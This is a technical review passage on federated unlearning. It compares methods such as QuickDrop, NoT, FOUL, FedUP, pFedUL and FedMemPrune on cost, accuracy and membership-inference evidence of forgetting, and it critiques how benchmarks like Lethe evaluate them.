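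The best-known result is QuickDrop's speed-up of 463.7 times, from 7,239.58 seconds for retraining to 15.61 seconds. This counts only computation time, and it is for forgetting one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, not a client. QuickDrop used 3 rounds and retraining used 30, so communication fell about tenfold. The rest of the speed-up came from using about 46 times less computation per round. That saving would matter little on slow connections, because uploading a 40 MB model once at 1 MB per second takes longer than QuickDrop's entire computation.

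Accuracy on the retained classes was 70.48%, compared with 74.95% after retraining. Ascent on the full dataset reached 74.83% in four rounds but took 1,046.50 seconds. When Dhasade and colleagues removed one of 20 clients with strongly non-IID data, accuracy was 70.89% on the retained data and 11.57% on the forget data, compared with 73.69% and 10.48% for the retrained model.

The savings require a lot of extra computation in advance. Making the synthetic data took 46% to 55% of total training time on the three datasets tested, so training took about twice as long. Further refining the synthetic images raised accuracy to 74.55% but required as many gradient calculations on real data as the original training.

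The preparation is wasted if nobody requests a removal, and the published times don't show how many requests would make it worthwhile. Dhasade and colleagues report 5,360 seconds for 200 rounds of original training, including the synthetic data, but 7,240 seconds for 30 rounds of retraining, so they probably measured the two in different ways.

### Flipping the sign of a layer

In *NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025), the server multiplies the weights of one layer, usually the first, by −1, and the remaining clients then train the model as usual. The method requires no advance preparation and no participation from the departing client.

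Suppose a unit in the first layer has weights (2, −1) and receives the inputs (3, 1), giving 5. Flipping the signs of the weights changes this to −5, which ReLU, a common activation function, turns into 0. Units that were active now output 0 and others become active, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. The loss rises sharply, and training on the retained data has to change those layers substantially. The first layer still detects the same patterns, but with the opposite sign, which should make recovery faster than starting from random weights.

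Khalil and colleagues support the need for a strong disturbance with a lower limit on training time. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the loss on the retained data and on the forget data. Without randomness in training, changing it from $\delta_0$ to $\delta_t$ takes a time of at least

$$t \ge \frac{(\delta_t - \delta_0)^2}{\Lambda^2\,\lvert F_{\text{ret}}(w_0) - F_{\text{ret}}(w_t)\rvert}$$

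where $\Lambda$ limits how quickly the difference can change as the parameters move. A finished model has little loss left to reduce on the retained data, so the denominator is small and forgetting by further training alone must be slow. Flipping a layer raises the initial loss and removes this obstacle. But a lower limit cannot show that forgetting will actually be fast. The proof that the flipped layer stays useful also excludes ReLU, for which Khalil and colleagues only conjecture that it approximately holds.

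The experimental evidence is stronger. Khalil and colleagues removed one of ten clients and counted all communication until the model had recovered:

| Data and network | Retraining | NoT | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 13.5 GB | 7.1 GB | 47% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 13.8 GB | 13.3 GB | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,230 GB | 542 GB | 56% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 734 GB | 609 GB | 17% |
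| Caltech-101, vision transformer | 1,760 GB | 808 GB | 54% |

The savings in computation are similar, so NoT usually needs at least half as much computation as retraining. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the model's accuracy on the forget data was 50.81% after NoT, close to the retrained model's 48.29%. Further training without the flip left it at 94.23%. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, however, accuracy on the forget data was 72.03% after NoT and 59.96% after retraining, so some of the client's influence probably remained.

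The choice of disturbance matters. In the vision transformer, adding noise to the same layer or replacing it with random weights worked about as poorly as further training alone. Khalil and colleagues tested only image classification.

### Separating or filtering what the model should forget

Another way to reduce recovery is to confine the change to a small part of the model. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* presents FOUL, which prepares such a part during training. Each client trains two feature extractors side by side. One learns to give similar outputs for all images of a class, and the other to capture how images within a class differ. A decoder must reconstruct the original image from both outputs together, so neither extractor can freely discard information.

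After an unlearning request, the server freezes the extractor for class features and changes only the other extractor. It looks for a change that aligns with the remaining clients' gradients and opposes the departing client's. The server needs no raw data, but it does need gradients that the clients computed on their own data, before or after the request.

FOUL assumes that the departing client's contribution consists mainly of style. This is plausible if one client holds sketches and another holds photographs of the same objects. It is less plausible if the client is a hospital with the only cases of a rare disease, because the frozen extractor would contain much of what the model learned from that hospital. FOUL also moves part of the work to training, where every client has to train additional networks, so it can't be added to a finished model.

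*FedUP* (Nan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the whole model unchanged and inserts a small filter between its feature extractor and its classifier. After an unlearning request, each remaining client runs its retained data through the feature extractor, groups similar outputs and calculates the centre of each group. It adds random noise to these centres and uploads them once. The server then trains the filter so that the centres pass through almost unchanged and the classifier still labels them correctly.

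If 19 clients each uploaded 100 centres of 512 numbers, the total would be about 4 MB, compared with 152 GB for retraining in the example. Nan and colleagues report that unlearning takes seconds instead of minutes. The noise provides only moderate privacy, since they consider values of $\varepsilon$ around 10 acceptable. At that level, one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000.

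The server trains the filter only on retained data, so the filter learns what to let through but not what to block. This can work for a class that no remaining client holds. If the remaining clients hold the same classes as the departing client, the filter has little basis for distinguishing the departing client's data from theirs.

Removing the filter restores the original model, whose parameters still contain everything learned from the departing client. Nan and colleagues present this reversibility as an advantage, but it is a serious weakness for erasure. An operator would have to delete the unfiltered model, and even then anyone with access to the filtered model's parameters could remove the filter.

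### Editing selected layers, and what "zero rounds" means

pFedUL is for personalised federated learning, in which clients share most of the model but keep some layers, often the last, to themselves. During training, the server keeps a running average of each client's squared updates for every shared parameter. A layer's score is the departing client's share of the total across all clients. With 20 similar clients, a typical score would be 0.05.

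After a request, the server changes only layers whose scores are clearly above average. It pushes each parameter in those layers further from its initial value, more strongly where the client's updates were large, and limits the change to 1% of the typical parameter size in that layer. Liu, Li and Zhang call this step gradient ascent, although the server has no gradient of the client's loss to follow. The remaining clients then retrain their personal layers for one or two passes over their data.

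The scores seem to identify relevant layers. On CIFAR-10, editing the six highest-scoring of 17 layers reduced the accuracy of a membership inference attack to 51.1%, close to the 50.2% for retraining, and left the remaining clients with 84.2% test accuracy. Editing the six lowest-scoring layers gave 68.7% attack accuracy and 81.3% test accuracy. Such a large effect from such small changes is surprising and needs independent confirmation.

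Unlearning took 574 seconds, 8.4 times faster than retraining, which took 4,826 seconds. The paper also reports zero communication rounds, but this count leaves out the broadcast of the edited layers to every remaining client and the local training that follows. In the example with 20 clients, the broadcast would move up to 0.76 GB, which is still very little. The clients don't have to upload anything, but they do have to take part.

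pFedUL's time of 574 seconds is harder to explain, because local training can't account for most of it. Retraining involved 1,000 passes over each client's data, while pFedUL needed at most two, and these updated only the personal layers. Yet pFedUL took as long as about 24 rounds of retraining.

### Who has to take part

The methods divide the work very differently between the departing client, the remaining clients and the original training run.

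| Method | Clients needed after a request | Data or records needed | Preparation during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected ascent | Departing client, then the others for recovery | Forget data, last local model, retained data | None |
| Subtraction and distillation | None | Sum of each client's updates, unlabelled server data | Storage |
| QuickDrop | Departing client for one round, the others for two | Synthetic data and a few real images | About doubles training time |
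| NoT | Remaining clients for recovery | Retained data | None |
| FOUL | Both groups, unless the server already has their gradients | Gradients from both groups | Additional networks |
| FedUP | Remaining clients for one upload | Noisy summaries of retained data | None |
| pFedUL | Remaining clients for one download and local training | Statistics on each client's updates | Storage and some server computation |

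An operator who saved nothing during training can use only projected ascent, NoT or FedUP on a finished model. Projected ascent is possible only if the departing client is still online. Of the other two, only NoT changes the original parameters, and it still requires many rounds from the remaining clients.

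## How much forgetting and accuracy the savings cost

Most of the savings described so far come from tests by the methods' own designers. Each group chose its own data, networks and stopping point, so an operator cannot choose between methods by comparing NoT's saving of 56% with pFedUL's speed-up of 8.4 times. Comparisons under shared conditions give less favourable results and show how easily a test can miss incomplete forgetting.

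### What a fair test measures

A fair test compares the unlearned model with a retrained one on the forget data, the retained data and new test data. It also includes a membership inference attack on individual records and measures computation, communication, storage and waiting time. None of the tests below does all of this.

Low accuracy on the forget data is weak evidence of successful unlearning, because a ruined model also scores low. In *Lethe*, a medical imaging benchmark, Chen and Shu (2026) removed one of 20 clients from a model that classifies blood cells. Plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 0% on that client's images, but also to 7.3% on the other clients' images. A model retrained without that client still classified 40.7% of its images correctly, because other clients had similar cells, so the right target for unlearning was 40.7% rather than 0%.

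A ruined model can also score high on the forget data. On retinal scans, ascent left the model with 100% accuracy on the forget data and 33% on the retained data, probably because it had started giving every scan the same label.

Membership attacks need similar care. A simple attack applies one confidence threshold to all records, although some records are easy for any model. The likelihood-ratio attack instead judges each record $z$ against reference models, some trained with the record and some without it:

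$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p\big(s(w_u, z) \mid \text{trained with } z\big)}{p\big(s(w_u, z) \mid \text{trained without } z\big)}$$

Here $s(w_u, z)$ is the unlearned model's confidence on the record. Suppose models trained without a certain image are about 60% confident on it, and models trained with it are about 95% confident. A confidence of 93% then suggests that the image was in the training data. If both kinds of model are about 95% confident on an easier image, we can't tell from a confidence of 93% whether that image was in the training data.

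Chen and Shu found that the simple attack stayed near chance even where the likelihood-ratio attack detected leftover influence. But the strongest version of the likelihood-ratio attack uses eight reference models trained without the forget data, so checking a real removal this way would take more computation than retraining.

Another common test trains the model on the forget data again and measures how quickly its accuracy on that data returns. Chen and Shu found that three passes over the data restored accuracy on a forgotten class even in the model retrained from scratch. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of incomplete removal only if the model retrained from scratch relearns more slowly.

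### Twelve methods on medical images

Lethe covers twelve unlearning methods and eight families of medical tasks, from classifying images to answering questions about scans. In the classification tests, the original training and the retraining each took 150 rounds. The other methods used five passes over the data to unlearn, then five recovery rounds. The table shows results for removing one client from the blood-cell model.

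| Model | Accuracy on forget data | Accuracy on retained data | Attack AUC | Speed-up (unlearning step only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.5% | 64.2% | not reported | – |
| Retrained | 40.7% | 60.4% | 48% | 1 |
| FedEraser | 44.5% | 65.1% | 56% | 0.6 |
| FedRecovery | 42.2% | 61.5% | 55% | 14.9 |
| FedQUIT | 35.0% | 61.4% | 49% | 24.5 |
| FedDNI (adds noise) | 49.4% | 66.5% | 51% | 107.2 |
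| NoT | 18.3% | 21.7% | 49% | 23.3 |
| Projected ascent | 10.8% | 17.7% | 53% | 25.1 |

FedEraser and FedRecovery kept their accuracy but left a weak membership signal. A second version of the attack gave similar AUCs, 55.7% and 57.2%. When Chen and Shu limited the attack to wrongly flagging 1% of outside records, it found 1% of the forget data after FedEraser and 2% after FedRecovery, compared with 1% after retraining. An attacker could therefore confidently identify almost no individual records.

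The signal was much stronger in segmentation, where a model outlines organs or lesions. After FedRecovery, the attack reached an AUC of 80.1% on one set of colonoscopy images. Yet the model's outlines on the forget data were about as good as the retrained model's, with overlap scores of 0.708 and 0.697, so the removal would have looked successful if judged by accuracy alone.

NoT and projected ascent did badly partly because of the test's fixed schedule. In Khalil and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, NoT needed about half as much communication as retraining to recover, but the schedule here allowed only five recovery rounds, which is 3% of 150. For projected ascent, Chen and Shu let the parameters move a distance of up to 10 from the reference model. The original and retrained classifiers were only 0.35 apart on average, so this limit was loose enough for projected ascent to ruin the model.

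The speed-ups also need correcting, because they leave out the recovery rounds. If a recovery round takes as long as a retraining round, a method that speeds up the unlearning step by a factor $s$ has an overall speed-up of

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{s} + \dfrac{R_{\text{rec}}}{R}}$$

where $R$ is the number of retraining rounds and $R_{\text{rec}}$ the number of recovery rounds. FedDNI's factor of 107 becomes 23, and FedRecovery's 14.9 becomes 10. With five recovery rounds out of 150, no method can exceed 30, however fast its unlearning step is. A method that needs 75 recovery rounds cannot exceed 2. Recovery therefore limits the savings more than the unlearning step does.

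FedEraser took longer than retraining on three of the four datasets with published times, and was at best 1.1 times as fast. This is puzzling because Chen and Shu set its local training to half the normal length, which should make it twice as fast as retraining even if the server saves updates every round. Their network was very small, so handling the stored updates may have taken longer than training.

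Other measurements are closer to the original claims for FedEraser. In *Image Feature Fusion-based Federated Client Unlearning (FCU)*, Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained DenseNet121, a larger image network, with five clients. FedEraser was about three times as fast as retraining, taking 906 seconds instead of 2,873 on brain scans and 672 instead of 2,038 on skin images.

Shen and colleagues' own method was faster still, at 245 and 120 seconds. On the brain scans, its error rate on the forget data was 12.4%, almost the same as the retrained model's 12.28%. But the departing client has to request retained images from other clients and blend them with its own. Sharing those images defeats the main purpose of federated learning, and measures of time and accuracy don't reflect this problem. The comparison also doesn't include a membership attack.

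### Why easy requests cannot rank the methods

Chen and Shu's main finding is that the difficulty of the request matters more than the choice of method. When they removed a single client, the methods that preserved accuracy were statistically indistinguishable across four datasets. Only methods based on gradient ascent were clearly worse.

One reason is that there is often little to forget. On images of colon tissue, the original model classified 5.4% of the departing client's images correctly and the retrained model 2.3%, so a perfect method would lower accuracy on them by only about three percentage points. Chen and Shu attribute this to other clients holding the same classes. But 5.4% is worse than random guessing among the dataset's nine classes, so the model had probably never learned to classify this client's images.

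Even the blood-cell test, where the difference was 7.8 points, cannot rule out a method that does nothing. FedDNI's accuracy on the forget data was slightly higher than the original model's, yet FedDNI is one of the methods that Chen and Shu could not tell apart. Judged by accuracy, the original model would also fit into that group.

Removing a whole class is harder. On endoscopy images, accuracy on the retained data was 63.6% after retraining, 62.1% after pruning the parts of the network most specific to the class, 57.3% after FedQUIT, and 13.8% after FedCARE, a form of gradient ascent designed to protect the retained data.

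Chen and Shu also removed a client that was the only holder of a class, and report that this widened the differences among the methods that preserve accuracy. Their blood-cell figures do not support this for most of those methods. Six of them, including FedEraser, FedRecovery and FedQUIT, had retained accuracies between 65.6% and 70.1%, a range of 4.5 points, compared with 5.1 points in the ordinary client removal. The harder request mainly identified fragile methods to avoid, such as FedCARE, which fell from 56.3% to 38.8%, and the results do not show which of the others is best.

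Most tests create non-IID data by dividing one dataset unevenly. In *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead gave nine clients handwritten digits and house numbers from three different collections. When one client asked to have its images of zero removed, the researchers switched off the neurons that responded most strongly to zeros. Accuracy on zeros fell to 0% for all nine clients, including the eight that had made no request, and overall accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.2%.

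Huang and colleagues also tested deletion followed by retraining, with only the requesting client retraining. The model still recognised 97.9% of that client's zeros, which they treat as a failure to forget. But this was not the full retraining that serves as a reference, and accuracy would probably be high even after full retraining, because the other clients still had zeros to learn from.

### What an average hides

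Much of what a model knows about a departing client's data, it also learned from other clients. The records that matter most for forgetting are those it gets right only because it trained on them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, identify these records with a memorization score:

$$m(z) = P(\text{original model is right on } z) - P(\text{retrained model is right on } z)$$

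If the original model classifies an unusual photograph correctly 95% of the time and retrained models do so 20% of the time, its score is 0.75. A typical photograph that both recognise scores near 0.

Wei and colleagues removed one of ten clients from a model trained on non-IID CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, then measured accuracy separately for records with high and low scores. In the table, FedMemPrune is their own method, and FedOSD is a form of gradient ascent that avoids conflicts with the remaining clients' gradients.

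| Model | Most memorized 5% | Least memorized 80% | All forget data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.7% | 65.3% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| FedOSD | 56.1% | 62.3% | 61.5% | 59.6% |
| FedRecovery | 42.9% | 61.7% | 60.9% | 48.0% |
| NoT | 47.0% | 64.7% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Projected ascent | 50.9% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| FedMemPrune | 27.3% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |

On all the forget data together, FedOSD is within 0.2 points of retraining and looks almost perfect. On the most memorized 5%, it is 34 points too high. The average hides this because the group is small and because FedOSD is 3 points too low on the least memorized 80%. FedMemPrune looks worse than FedOSD on the average but is much closer to retraining where it matters. (The overall averages are roughly 3 to 4 points higher than the group figures imply, which the paper does not explain.)

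The most memorized records are often unusual ones, like a hospital's only cases of a rare disease. Good forgetting on average does little for a patient who has asked for erasure if the model still has that patient's scan memorized.

The retrained model's 21.7% may be somewhat too low as a reference. Wei and colleagues selected these records partly because retrained models got them wrong, and if those same models also served as the reference, chance errors would lower the reference score. The figure also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. However, this would not explain the large differences between the unlearning methods.

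FedMemPrune resets the parameters that the remaining clients' gradients change least, then continues training with those clients. Resetting 40% of the parameters brought the model close to a retrained one in about half the time. Without any reset, the model still retained the most memorized records, but the resets that improved forgetting used up much of the time saved. Resetting 60% or more made the model forget too much and took nearly as long as retraining.

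### Whether shorter retraining would do as well

An operator could also save resources by retraining for fewer rounds. The resulting model would not be trained on the forget data, and the server would not need to store any history. The only drawback would be lower accuracy. An unlearning method is useful only if it does better than this with the same resources, but few papers make the comparison.

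In *EASE*, Ding, Wu and Huang (2026) train small adapters on top of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, using captioned photographs divided among ten clients. Their method uses stored updates to find directions in which the departing client moved the parameters but the other clients did not. It removes the model's movement along those directions and adds a penalty to later training for moving back along them.

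The table shows the results for removing one client. Recall is the share of queries for which the model ranks the correct image or caption first.

| Model | Communication | Recall on retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, 25% of rounds | 65.6 MB | 62.3% |
| Retraining, 50% of rounds | 131.3 MB | 79.8% |
| Retraining, 75% of rounds | 196.9 MB | 87.1% |
| Full retraining | 262.5 MB | 90.7% |
| EASE | 52.5 MB | 86.5% |

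EASE achieves 24 points more recall than the shortest retraining run and uses less communication. Retraining would need about 73% of its rounds to match EASE's recall, based on linear interpolation between the results at 50% and 75%. At equal recall, EASE therefore reduces communication by a factor of about 3.6, compared with a factor of 5 relative to full retraining. This comparison excludes the storage needed for every client's updates.

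Stopping after 75% of the rounds saves a quarter of the communication and lowers recall by 3.6 points. This makes early stopping a serious alternative to methods with small savings, such as NoT, which saved at most 17% on CIFAR-100. A run planned to be short might do better than one stopped early.

Ding and colleagues were testing their own method, and some of their other results are hard to explain. FedEraser used as much communication as full retraining, but its recall on the forget data was 69.8%, compared with 0.1% for the retrained model. FedEraser restarts from the initial model, so it is unclear how so much of the forget data's influence could remain.

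The retrained model's 0.1% is also surprising. CLIP has already learned to match everyday photographs with text, and the remaining clients have similar photographs, so a retrained model should match many photographs it has never seen. Ding and colleagues also describe NoT, Khalil and colleagues' method, as subtracting the departing client's contribution, which it does not do. Their ranking of the other methods is therefore doubtful. The comparison with shorter retraining is more convincing because it relies mainly on retained recall.

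Plain ascent had a recall of 1.8% on the forget data, close to retraining, but only 1.6% on the retained data, compared with 90.7%.

### The scale of the tests

The main experiments in these comparisons used between five and 20 clients. That is realistic for a group of hospitals, but the results provide little evidence about how the methods would perform across millions of phones. In a much larger test, Tao and colleagues ran FATS with 3,550 clients.

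The models were small too. Lethe's main classification network has 0.88 million parameters, and its largest model has 11.6 million trainable parameters. Wei and colleagues' ResNet-34 has about 21 million. The largest CLIP model that Ding and colleagues used has several hundred million parameters, but they kept those fixed and trained only the adapters and small output networks.

None of these tests removes a client from a large language model. Lethe comes closest, with tests on questions about medical images, but its larger version keeps the text encoder fixed. On one set of radiology questions, accuracy on the departing client's data was 49% before unlearning, 24% after retraining, and between 16% and 24% after the tested methods. On a set of pathology questions, it was 50% before unlearning and 51% after retraining, so accuracy could not show whether a method had forgotten anything.

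Storage would become a much larger problem with language models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. In the example with 20 clients and 50 saved rounds, FedEraser's history would grow from 40 GB to 14 TB. Training only adapters would avoid most of this and also reduce the resources needed for retraining. Ding and colleagues' full retraining run, for example, transferred only 262.5 MB.
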